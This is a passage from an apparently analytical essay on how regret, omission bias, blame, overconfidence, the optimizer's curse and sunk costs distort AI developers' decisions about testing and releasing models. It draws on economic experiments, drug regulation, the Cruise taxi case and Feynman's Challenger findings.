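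Taken strictly, this theory rules out selling below an earlier peak at any price under 128, so the 58% of sales made below a peak are not direct evidence for it. The theory is supported by the fact that students seldom sold more than two or three steps below the peak, as if they were waiting for it and settled for slightly less. Slow reactions could produce the same pattern when the price changes twice a second. Viefers and Strack therefore fitted a statistical model that allowed for random errors and lapses of attention, and compared versions with and without regret. The version with regret did better for 22 of the 44 students, after a penalty for its extra complexity. According to *Regret and economic decision making*, a VoxEU column on the experiment, regret made students willing, on average, to gamble for prices up to 24% higher than they had first planned.

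Waiting was usually sensible in the experiment, although the published version (Strack and Viefers, 2021) compares it with the behaviour of managers who keep putting money into failing projects. By the paper's formula, a price three steps below its peak had a 77% chance of climbing back before the round ended, and a seller without regret would have been waiting for a price of 128 anyway. Regret led sellers to plan to sell too early, and waiting partly corrected that mistake.

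Suppose a developer planned to launch in March, when its model led the market and a successful release would have gained 10. Testing overran, a competitor caught up, and by May a successful release would gain only 6. Launching now makes the loss of 4 final, so the developer may hold the model for improvements that might restore its lead. Whether it should wait depends on how likely the lead is to return. The price in the experiment tended to rise, whereas a finished model's lead tends to shrink as competitors release their own. Waiting to avoid a final loss could therefore hurt a developer much more than it hurt the students, although no experiment has tested this.

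### What people expect to find out

Regret requires some knowledge of what the other choice would have brought. In an experiment at the University of Trento, Fioretti, Vostroknutov and Coricelli (2022, *Dynamic Regret Avoidance*) varied how much of this sellers would learn. The 154 participants each went through 48 markets. In each market, they acquired an asset at a set moment and chose when to sell it, while its price moved around an average of €5. A label on the screen told them from the start whether they would see the later prices after selling. The label did not affect payoffs, and participants had to wait for the market to close either way, so someone who cared only about money would have ignored it.

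In both kinds of market, participants were more likely to keep the asset if its past peak had been high, but in Fioretti and colleagues' regressions, knowing that they would see later prices weakened this effect by about a third. Fioretti and colleagues conclude that people who will see later prices also try to avoid regret about selling before a new peak, and so hold on for longer when much of the market remains. The evidence for this is less firm, because the early reluctance to sell is statistically significant if "early" ends at period 25 or 28 of the 50, but not if it ends at period 30 or 32.

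Developers usually learn about their flawed releases but not about the sound models they held back. OpenAI could publish an account of what it had missed in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but nobody can write the equivalent about GPT-6.1 Astra because the public never used it. In the example where regret is half of any shortfall, a developer who will never learn that a held model was sound has no regret to fear from holding it, so the −5 disappears and the threshold falls from 14% to 10%. Unequal feedback can therefore make a developer too cautious even if it doesn't especially dread causing harm.

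If a developer holds back a model and another company releases a similar one that does well, the developer can see roughly what it gave up. *Ignorance is Bliss* (2021) develops a theory in which people who dislike regret try to make the same choice as a partner, because then neither learns how the rejected option would have turned out. Applied to AI companies, the theory suggests that fear of regret could lead them all to hold back their models or all to release them. However, companies also have commercial reasons to match each other's launches, so similar timing would not be evidence of fear of regret.

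The best-controlled experiment on this question found no effect of anticipated regret. In *Time Pressure and Regret in Sequential Search*, Klimm, Kocher and colleagues (2022) preregistered their predictions and then recruited 192 students in Munich to buy an item worth 50 points. Each student saw a random price between 1 and 100, and could buy at the lowest price so far or pay between 2 and 4 points to see another. Half of the students knew that they would see further prices after buying, so they could expect to regret buying too soon. This group looked at 3.7 prices on average and the other group looked at 3.8, while the best number was about 4.6. The groups did not differ in the first task either, before anyone had experienced regret.

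Klimm and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Trento result because their students in Munich had to request and pay for each new price, and could go back to an old one. Participants in Trento also lost little by waiting, because prices kept returning to the same average. Ordering another safety test resembles the Munich task, since the developer pays for each test and can usually still release the model afterwards. Choosing when to launch in a changing market is more like selling an asset. Anticipated regret may therefore affect the timing of a launch more than the number of tests, though two student experiments are weak evidence for this.

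Regret the students had already felt did change their behaviour. Those who learned they had bought too soon requested about one more price in the next task than those who had made the same mistake without finding out. In the group that saw later prices, students who learned they had searched too long requested about one fewer. These corrections did not raise their earnings, partly because some were too large. Similarly, a company whose last release went badly may test its next model more heavily even if that model carries much less risk.

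Klimm and colleagues also put half the students under time pressure by taking away a point for every four seconds they spent on a price. In the first task, these students looked at fewer prices on average and earned 13 points, compared with 23 for those with plenty of time. With practice, time pressure no longer changed how long they searched. AI developers get little practice with major releases, so pressure from a competitor's announcement may affect them as time pressure affected the students in the first task.

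At the end, before seeing any offers, students named the highest price they would accept, and a computer bought for them as soon as an offer fell within that limit. When students lost 2 points for each further price they saw, they stopped at the best moment 70% of the time, up from 50%. When they lost 4 points, the figure rose from 67% to 80%. Practice alone doesn't explain the improvement, because 47 students who had never done the earlier tasks chose similar limits.

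### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action as worse than equal harm from inaction. Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people about a vaccine against a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. Many would refuse the vaccine even if its side effects killed fewer than 10. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) described a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. Many readers thought it worse for him to recommend a dish that would make the opponent ill than to say nothing while the opponent ordered it, although the intention and the result were the same. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated this work in a preregistered study and found the same difference.

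The vaccine result is more controversial. Connolly and Reb (2003) argued that it depended on how researchers had asked the question, and found little sign of the bias with other methods. Baron and Ritov (2004) replied with new data that again showed the bias. Prentice and Koehler (2003) objected that people may be condemning unusual choices rather than active ones. Baron and Ritov found a small effect of that kind, but it could not explain the whole bias.

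This objection matters for AI companies because it is unclear which of their options counts as doing nothing. Companies normally release finished models, and once they have announced a date, someone has to act to stop the launch. An earlier bad outcome can also reverse the usual pattern of regret. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) asked people about football coaches who had just lost a match. People expected a coach who kept the same team and lost again to feel more regret than one who changed the team and lost again. After a failed evaluation, a manager might likewise most regret letting the launch go ahead as planned.

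Critics of drug regulation have long argued that regulators err towards delay. If an official approves a harmful drug, its victims can be identified and legislators hold hearings, but patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it could have saved them. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tested part of this argument by using the burden of each disease to calculate what chance of approving an ineffective drug regulators should accept in a clinical trial. The usual limit in the United States is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, they found a best limit of between 24% and 28%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than the usual limit.

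The regulators' standard was therefore much too cautious for one disease and slightly too lenient for the other. A rule that responds too little to the stakes would produce that pattern, but a general fear of acting would not. The students in the sequential choice experiments also responded too little to the stakes. The comparison with AI developers is limited because a regulator earns nothing by approving a drug, while a developer earns revenue from a release and loses customers by waiting.

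### When blame makes caution rational

A person who expects unfair blame may be rational to avoid it. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, consider a clinic deciding whether its radiologists should use AI to read cancer scans. In their illustrative figures, for every 1,000 patients, the AI helps the radiologist find 25 cancers she would have missed and leads her to miss 10 she would have found. It also improves her accuracy with healthy patients. The average value per patient rises from 0.18 without the AI to 0.40 with it.

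Lehner and Yeo then add blame and praise to the calculation. A missed cancer will probably lead to a review of how it happened, so they assume an 80% chance that someone traces the miss to the AI. Nobody reviews a correct diagnosis, so they assume a 1% chance that someone notices the AI deserved the credit. Blame for a noticed miss subtracts 30 from the value to the clinic, and praise for a noticed success adds 5. With these figures, using the AI is worth only 0.15 to the clinic, less than the 0.18 it had before, so the clinic is better off without the AI even though it would more than double the average value per patient.

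The 10 cancers missed because of the AI account for almost the whole drop. But the clinic would do slightly better with the AI if the blame for each were 26 instead of 30, or if reviewers traced 70% of them instead of 80%. The example shows that blame can reverse a decision, but not that it usually does.

Lehner and Yeo's real example is Cruise, the self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors. According to an analysis Cruise published in September 2023, its cars caused 94% fewer accidents than human drivers doing similar work. About a week later, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged her some 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors took the cars off the road everywhere. Lehner and Yeo argue that one accident that a human driver would not have caused outweighed a much better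 average record. The case is less clear than they suggest, because California's regulator also accused Cruise of withholding footage of the dragging, and concealing evidence deserves a penalty whatever the company's accident rate.

A manager at an AI company can face the same problem. Suppose a manager's career gains 1 from releasing a sound model and loses 6 from releasing a flawed one, in the same proportion as the company's 10 and 60. If public blame adds another 6 to the loss, the manager's threshold falls to a 1/13 chance of a flaw, or about 8%. With a 10% chance of a flaw and no test available, the manager holds the model back and the company loses a release worth 3 on average. This is an incentive problem rather than a bias by the definition used here, because the manager has correctly worked out what is best for their own career. If the company blames people mainly for late launches,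 the same reasoning leads managers to release too early.

Changing how people use the AI can remove much of the blame. In Lehner and Yeo's simulations, the clinic and its patients both gain if the radiologist accepts only the AI's confident findings of cancer and reads all other scans herself, since the AI can then no longer cause a missed cancer. They also suggest running new parole-advice software alongside the old program, so that the old program's mistakes become visible too. An AI developer could similarly use a limited release to record errors its current model makes that the new one would have avoided. This would give it evidence of the harm from holding the new model back, which developers usually lack.

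### Whether regret should count

An expected value calculation should cover everything people care about, including regret. Loomes and Sugden argued that taking regret into account is not necessarily irrational. On their view, a developer who pays for a second test for peace of mind gets a real benefit, as does a traveller who buys insurance.

This is a good argument for a private choice, but most of the consequences of a release fall on other people. In the example, feeling the loss three times as heavily adds 120 to a harm of 60. If the 60 already includes the harm to users and outsiders, adding 120 means counting the distress of a few executives as twice as bad as the harm to everyone else. People may also overestimate how bad they will feel. Gilbert and colleagues (2004) found that passengers who had narrowly missed a train felt less regret than others expected them to.

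Regret can also make plans inconsistent. Under the *minimax regret* rule, people ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. In the example, releasing the model could bring a regret of 60 and holding it a regret of only 10, so a developer following this rule would hold the model even if the chance of a flaw were one in a million. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) describes a student who follows the rule and plans to play one day and study the next. By the second day, she can no longer choose to study on both days. Without that option in the comparison, playing again carries the smaller regret, so she abandons her plan even though she has learned nothing new. She would have kept to it if she had still compared her choices with the lost option.

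A better defence of the fearful developer is that causing harm is morally worse than failing to provide a benefit. Many philosophers accept some version of this view, and a company that holds it can defend the 5% threshold in the example as a value judgement. The company should then give harm the same weight in every release decision, including when a competitor is about to release first.

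## How overconfidence makes further testing look unnecessary

An overconfident developer is more likely to skip worthwhile tests, because they expect no result to change their mind. A developer who fears regret may instead run tests that aren't worth running.

### Three errors with one name

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists call "overconfidence". Overestimation means believing one did better than one did, as when a student who got three answers right thinks she got five. Overplacement means wrongly rating oneself above other people. Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is accurate. In earlier studies of overprecision, people answered questions such as the length of the Nile with a range they were 90% sure of, but the range contained the right answer less than half the time.

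These errors affect a release decision at different points. A team that overestimates its own work starts by underestimating the chance of a flaw. Overplacement matters when a company compares itself with competitors, for example by arguing that it should launch first because the others would be less careful. Overprecision pushes estimates so close to 0 or 100% that a test result can no longer move them across the release threshold. It can also lead a developer to trust a test too much.

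When a question has only two answers, such as whether a model has a flaw, overestimation and overprecision are hard to tell apart. A manager who is too sure that the model is sound both overrates the work (overestimation) and is too certain of that judgement (overprecision). Moore and Healy criticise earlier research on overestimation for not separating the two, since about three quarters of the studies asked people how sure they were of single answers.

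### A manager who puts the chance of a flaw at 1%

In the release example, the chance of a flaw is 10%, and a test that costs 1 catches 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound models. Suppose the manager puts the chance of a flaw at 1% instead. Out of 1,000 such models, the manager would expect 8 true alarms and 99 false ones. After an alarm, the manager would put the chance of a flaw at 8/107, or 7.5%, still below the release threshold of 14%. The manager would release the model whatever the test result, so the test looks worthless.

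The manager releases the model at once and expects this to be worth 9.3. Releasing it is actually worth 3, and testing first would have been worth 5.9. Planning for a second test doesn't change the manager's mind. Two alarms in a row would raise the manager's estimate to 39%, enough to hold the model, but the manager considers a first alarm so unlikely that the whole plan seems worth only about 0.3.

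One remedy is to challenge the manager's 1% estimate, either with an independent estimate or with a premortem, in which a team imagines that the launch has failed and explains why. Another is to require the first test even if the manager thinks it unnecessary. After an alarm, the manager's estimate rises to 7.5%, which is within the range where another test is worth running (4% to 38%). The manager would then order a second test and hold the model if that also raised an alarm. On average this is worth about 5.6, so a compulsory first test recovers most of the loss even if the manager remains overconfident.

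Being too sure that a model is flawed can also lead people to skip testing. Someone who put the chance of a flaw at 45% would still put it at 15% if a test came back clear. That is just above the threshold, so they would hold the model back without testing it. That decision is worth 0, so this error loses more value than the overconfident manager's.

A manager can also overrate the test while judging the model correctly. This does no harm in the base example, because the true chance of a flaw after a clear result, 2.4%, is low enough for release. But if releasing a flawed model would lose 1,000 instead of 60, the threshold for release falls to 1%, and the developer should test again. A manager who believes that the test catches 99% of flaws would put the chance of a flaw at 0.1% and release the model, losing about 14 on average.

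### How much a clean record proves

Trust in a model often comes from a run of clean results. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 clean trials therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate not ruled out is 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

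If rare failures are enough to make a model harmful, 300 trials without a failure are only weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose flawed models fail once in 1,000 uses and sound models never do. A flawed model would then pass all 300 trials 74% of the time. If the estimated chance of a flaw was 10% before testing, a clean run would lower it only to 7.6%. A manager who treats the clean run as proof and lowers the estimate to 1% is more confident than the trials justify.

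These figures also assume that the trials are independent. If a developer produced the 300 trials by writing ten versions of each of 30 questions, and the model always handled all ten versions of a question the same way, they would count as only 30 trials, and the true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

The trials must also resemble real use. If testers missed a kind of request that makes up 5% of real use, and the model failed on a fifth of those requests, it would fail on 1% of all requests, no matter how many trials it had passed. Trials with real users reduce this problem but do not remove it, as OpenAI learned from its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

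### Choosing the best of several versions

Developers often compare several versions of a model before deciding which to release, and the comparison makes the winner look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when each estimate is right on average. If two versions are equally good and each is independently as likely to score too high as too low, there is a 75% chance that at least one scores too high, and the developer will choose one that does.

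The effect grows with the number of options. When all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimated value of the chosen option is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The table applies Smith and Winkler's figures to the release example. It assumes that a thorough analysis would give every version a 10% chance of a flaw, and that the developer's estimates have a standard deviation of four percentage points around that figure.

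| Versions compared | Average estimated chance of a flaw in the winner | Apparent value of releasing it | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3 | Test |
| 3 | 6.6% | 5.4 | Test |
| 5 | 5.4% | 6.2 | Test |
| 10 | 3.8% | 7.3 | Release untested |

The true value of releasing any of these versions is 3. But when a developer chooses from ten, the average estimate for the chosen version falls below 4%, the point at which testing stops being worthwhile. Comparing more versions can therefore make a developer less willing to test the one it chooses.

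The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options really differ, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction gives new figures for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not 0.22 as originally reported. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If a faulty evaluation inflates every version's score equally, no version gains an advantage over the others, but the developer will overrate them all.

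The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that people who pick the highest estimate will expect too much of their choice, even though they are not choosing badly. This can do serious damage in a release decision, because the developer must also judge whether the chosen model is safe enough to release without another test.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose the true chance of a flaw in similar versions averages 10%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The developer's estimates, with their larger standard deviation of four points, then get a weight of one fifth (2² divided by 2² + 4²). An estimate of 3.8% becomes 8.8%, and the test is worth running after all. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, which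 is a fair objection for a new kind of model. A simpler solution is to put the chosen version through a fresh test and judge it on that result alone, because luck on the fresh test played no part in the choice.

### Confidence and the search for information

The overconfident manager in the example skips the test after calculating that it has no value. Experiments suggest that people who don't make this calculation also look for less information when they feel confident. The effect of confidence is hard to isolate because confident people are usually also more accurate, and so need less information.

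Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, separated confidence from accuracy in a visual judgement task. The evidence was weak in one condition and stronger but more variable in another. People were equally accurate in both, but when the evidence was more variable they were less confident and more often asked for further information before answering. The experiment had only 20 participants, but a preregistered replication with 50 gave the same result. In a later study of colour judgements, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, lower confidence predicted more requests to see the evidence again, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and speed.

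People who know a little about a subject may be less curious about it than people who know nothing. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an experiment on medical diagnosis in which some participants received brief information about a disease. Their rate of requesting more information was 15 percentage points lower than that of participants who had received none, and 22 points lower than that of participants who had received longer information. If this carries over to AI testing, a developer that has run one short evaluation may be less inclined to test further than one that has run none.

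Consumer research supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. According to the review in *Thinking without knowing*, people who felt they knew more about buying a home were less likely to use an educational website on the subject, but some of them may have been right that they didn't need it. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* notes that there is little direct evidence on how people search for information when their confidence is distorted, the case most relevant to the overconfident manager.

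Umphres (2020), in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, found in seven experiments with 5,484 participants that people become slightly less overconfident as they make more judgements. In one experiment, people estimated the weights of nine animals from photographs and gave the probability that each estimate was within 10% of the truth. They gave an average probability of 46% but were right 8% of the time. Their confidence fell by 0.6 percentage points per question, and at that rate it would have taken more than 60 questions to match their accuracy. Only 12% of the people whom Umphres asked to predict their own confidence expected it to fall.

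The decline in confidence may not come from learning that the task is hard. When people made five estimates but rated their confidence in only one, those who gave the rating late in the series were about as confident as those who gave it early. Umphres concludes that people rate their confidence in each judgement by comparing it with their earlier ones. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself. When Umphres repeatedly drew new samples from the data, the difference between people who gave one rating and people who gave several was statistically significant in only 24% of the samples. Still, a tester who assesses ten models in a row might be less sure about the last than the first for reasons unrelated to the models.

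### Near misses and the space shuttle

People can also misread a near miss as a success. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in failure but, by luck, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success.

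In further studies by Dillon and Tinsley, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who did not. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager who has been through several near misses might therefore correctly estimate a 10% chance of a flaw but still act as if it were much lower, and asking for the estimate would not reveal the problem.

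The effect of a near miss depends on how people explain it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes a paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin in which people made riskier decisions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, says in *interpreting near misses* that people who credit good prevention take fewer precautions afterwards. Those who credit luck take about as many as people who have heard of no near miss.

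Near misses may also go unreported. Peter Madsen studied two decades of unmanned NASA flights and found that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency's safety climate was poor, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). For an AI company, a near miss might be a dangerous answer that the user happened to ignore. Reviewers who count that conversation as safe are using a sign of a flaw to support the conclusion that the model is sound.

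The physicist Richard Feynman described this overconfidence at NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals of the booster rockets, although the seals were not designed to erode. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when the damage was three times as deep as on one of those flights, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". They did not understand what caused the erosion, so they had no reason to think it would stay that shallow on later flights.

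Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The flight record could not support a risk estimate as low as 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 without a loss was 79%, so those successes were consistent with the engineers' estimate. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in the loss of the vehicle, or about 1 in 68.

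Feynman estimated the risk from the main engines himself, using their past failures. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, only three of them in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At 500 seconds per mission, that is a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting problems that NASA already knew about and had not solved. NASA's managers put the total risk at 1 in 100,000.

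Engineers also disagreed with each other. Those at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated it at 1 in 300. Being close to the work evidently did not guarantee a realistic estimate. Feynman left open whether the managers believed their own figure or were exaggerating for an outside audience. If they were exaggerating, the cause was an incentive to mislead, and better calibration would not have changed what they said in public.

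### When people are not confident enough

People are not always overconfident. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each and paid them partly for accurate estimates of their own score and another student's. The table shows the estimates they made after taking each quiz but before seeing the answers.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Rating of self against another student |
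|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 0.48 too high |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.04 too high |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 1.36 too low |

Students underestimated their scores on easy quizzes but overrated themselves against others, and did the reverse on hard quizzes. Umphres found a similar pattern when people guessed the number of sweets of one colour in a jar. They were 51% confident that a guess was within 10 of the truth, but were right 11% of the time. They were 70% confident that it was within 60, and were right 81% of the time.

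Moore and Healy argue that sensible reasoning from poor information can produce these errors. A student who expects to score 5, and has only a vague impression of how the quiz went, should guess somewhere between 5 and the score that impression suggests. The guess tends to be too high after a hard quiz and too low after an easy one. Students know even less about other people's scores, so those guesses stay closer to 5.

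A developer whose past models were nearly all sound should give some weight to that record when it sees ambiguous warning signs in a new model, and put the chance of a flaw lower than the signs alone would suggest. If the model turns out to be flawed, outsiders may call the developer overconfident even though it used its evidence well. People also tend to overestimate rare dangers, such as injury in a terrorist attack, so a developer whose models seldom have flaws might test them too much.

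Overprecision is harder to explain away. Moore and Healy's students gave ranges they were about 90% sure of, but these contained the true score only 73% of the time. The figure was 55% before students took the quiz and 86% afterwards. AI developers estimating how a new model will behave among millions of users are more like the students who had not yet taken the quiz, which suggests that their ranges may be much too narrow. But quizzes are a poor guide to how well specialists judge their own systems.

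A company could measure its staff's overconfidence by recording their estimates and comparing them with what happens. Major releases are too rare for this comparison to show much. If each of 20 releases had a 10% chance of a flaw, there would still be a 12% chance that all of them were sound, and a manager who had put the risk at 1% each time would appear to be right. Forecasts of individual evaluation results would provide hundreds of comparisons in far less time, but someone who predicts test results well may still misjudge what users will do with the model.

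## How sunk costs pull a project towards launch

Sunk costs can lead a developer to release a flawed model even when it has correctly estimated the chance of a flaw, because holding the model back would seem to waste the money spent on training. This differs from overconfidence, which leads a developer to release a flawed model by making it underestimate that chance.

In the release example, suppose that training cost 40. The developer had expected a much larger gain, but competitors have caught up, and releasing a sound model would now gain only 10. Subtracting the 40 gives −30 for releasing a sound model, −100 for releasing a flawed one and −40 for holding. Every result falls by 40, so the differences between them do not change and the release threshold stays at 14%.

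Now suppose that holding the model feels like losing 60% of the training cost, or 24, while releasing it feels like putting the money to use. If p is the chance of a flaw, the two options feel equal when

10 − 70p = −24,

which gives p = 34/70, or about 49%. After an alarm the chance of a flaw is 47%. Releasing the model then has an expected value of −22.9, which the developer prefers to a felt loss of 24. If it cannot run another test, it releases the model, at a true expected loss of about 23.

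A second test would prevent most of this loss. The biased developer would hold the model after a second alarm, which raises the chance of a flaw to 88%. After a clear result, the chance of a flaw would be 16.5%, and the developer would release the model and lose about 1.5 on average. Including the cost of the test, the developer would lose about 1.9 instead of 23.

*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) analyses people for whom quitting a project feels like losing a fixed fraction of what they have spent so far. In one example, each round on a slot machine has a one-in-three chance of paying $10. The first round costs $3 and the second $4, so the first gains $0.33 on average and the second loses $0.67. For someone who feels a third of past spending as a loss, quitting after an unlucky first round feels like losing $1, which is worse than the $0.67 they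 expect to lose by playing again. They therefore play again, and lose $0.11 on average over the whole visit. People who don't foresee their bias start playing because they expect to stop after one round, while those who do foresee it don't play at all and miss the average gain of $0.33 from a single round. In longer projects, the losses of people who don't foresee the bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps, because each step adds to the spending they don't want to waste.

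The same distinction matters in the release example when only one test is available. A developer that doesn't foresee its bias pays 1 for the test, expecting to follow the result and gain 5.9 on average. It then releases the model whatever the result, and gains only 2 on average. A developer that foresees its bias releases the model without the test and gains 3 on average. Foreseeing the bias saves the cost of the test but doesn't prevent the release of a flawed model.

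### When past spending should count

In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the essayist Gwern quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues (2007) that when nobody knows a project's total cost, the money a developer has already spent without success is evidence about how much more the project will need. Past spending is irrelevant to the decision only if the chance of success stays constant however much the developer has spent.

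Suppose a developer has worked for six months on a fault in a model. If such repairs usually take seven months, the developer is probably close to fixing it and should continue. If they usually work within weeks or not at all, six months of failure is a reason to stop. Spending on safety work can also make a flaw less likely, but if the developer's 10% estimate of the chance of a flaw already accounts for that work, it should not count the work again.

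A company's reputation may also depend on whether it finishes what it starts. Cohen and Erev (2021), in *Over and Under Commitment to a Course of Action*, mention that continued investment in Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, may have been an attempt to improve the project's future reputation. An AI company that abandons an expensive model may similarly find it harder to raise money or keep staff. It may also be so short of cash that it badly needs the revenue from a launch. These future consequences belong in the calculation, but for release to be the better choice after an alarm, the company would have to lose about 23 by holding the model, more than twice what it would gain from releasing a sound one.

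### The classic experiments

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played managers making an investment decision. Staw varied whether the students were personally responsible for an earlier investment and whether it had turned out well. Students responsible for a failure put more money into it than students responsible for a success put into theirs. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) summarises later research in which managers, after bad news, gave more money to an investment they had chosen themselves than to one a colleague had chosen. The company had already spent money in both cases, so this comparison measures the effect of responsibility rather than of spending.

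*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports an experiment on how earlier spending affects the decision to continue a project. Students imagined running an airline company that had spent most of a $10 million budget on developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) chose to spend the remaining money to finish the plane. Another 60 students were asked whether to spend $1 million to start developing such a plane against the same competitor, and only 10 (17%) said yes. The answers were identical when Arkes and Blumer raised the cost of the new project to $10 million, so the students had not rejected it just because $1 million sounded too cheap for such a plane.

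The spending may also have made students more optimistic about the plane. When Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate its chance of financial success, the average was 41% for the nearly finished plane and 34% for the new one. This seven-point difference seems too small to explain the gap between 85% and 17%, but it could matter when a release decision is close. The two projects also differ in how much of the plane has been built, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of money spent from the effect of progress made.

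Students were less likely to choose to finish the plane when the story was about someone else's company. Even so, 37 of 58 (64%) chose to finish it, whereas 2 of 37 (5%) chose to start one. An outside adviser might therefore be less affected by sunk costs than the executive who ordered the training run, but would still be affected.

Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. They sold theatre season tickets and randomly assigned buyers to pay the normal price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference was not significant over the last five plays. This is fairly weak evidence, because each group had fewer than 20 people and the larger discount had no more effect than the smaller one.

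Studying economics made little difference. Another problem asked students to imagine that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another that they expected to enjoy more, and then noticed that both were on the same weekend. Among economics students who had covered sunk costs that term, 33% chose the $100 trip, compared with 36% of psychology students who had never taken economics. Executives who know what sunk costs are may still be influenced by them when deciding whether to launch a model.

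Arkes and Blumer suggest two reasons why past spending is hard to ignore. One comes from prospect theory, in which each further loss hurts less than the last, so a developer that already feels it has lost money will be less afraid of losing more. The other is that people don't want to appear wasteful. When students had to throw away one of two identical dinners, 21 of 89 chose to eat the one that had cost $5 and two chose the one that had cost $3. The rest had no preference.

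### Replications with mixed results

Other researchers have had trouble repeating Staw's result. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw's study, lists this failure and one attempt with mixed results, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022). A later preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, had already compared decisions about advertising and product design in seven experiments and found little sign that people favoured projects that were doing badly.

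These results cast doubt on the effect of personal responsibility more than on the effect of spending, which Arkes and Blumer measured separately. Gwern cites a meta-analysis that traces escalation to several causes, including a wish to protect one's image, conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and a lack of information or alternatives. A single average for "escalation" would mix biases with choices that were sensible for the person making them, so it would be a poor guide to any one release decision.

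### Past spending or misread evidence

Companies often review new products in stages, deciding each time whether to continue. This resembles a release decision more closely than a choice between ski trips does. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone proposed that managers would be especially reluctant to stop innovative projects, perhaps because such products generate more excitement. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that Schmidt and Calantone's results showed that innovative projects do attract strong commitment, which often leads managers to keep investing in failing ones. If so, the reluctance to stop may be stronger for a new generation of AI model than for a minor update, and the new generation probably carries more risk.

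Biyalogorsky and colleagues studied why managers continue with failing products. They gave 142 business students and mid-level managers a case about a company that could spend $2.5 million to launch an improved valve for trucks. In the case, some participants decided whether to launch the valve and then managed it, and their careers depended on its success. Others gave anonymous opinions about its prospects while their boss decided, then spent the next two years on a different project.

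Both groups then learned that the valve had won a much smaller share of the market than expected, because of a production problem that nobody could fix. A financial report showed that the company would do better to drop the product and sell the equipment. Biyalogorsky and colleagues left out 12 people who had not favoured the launch and found that 68 of the other 130 (52%) kept the product.

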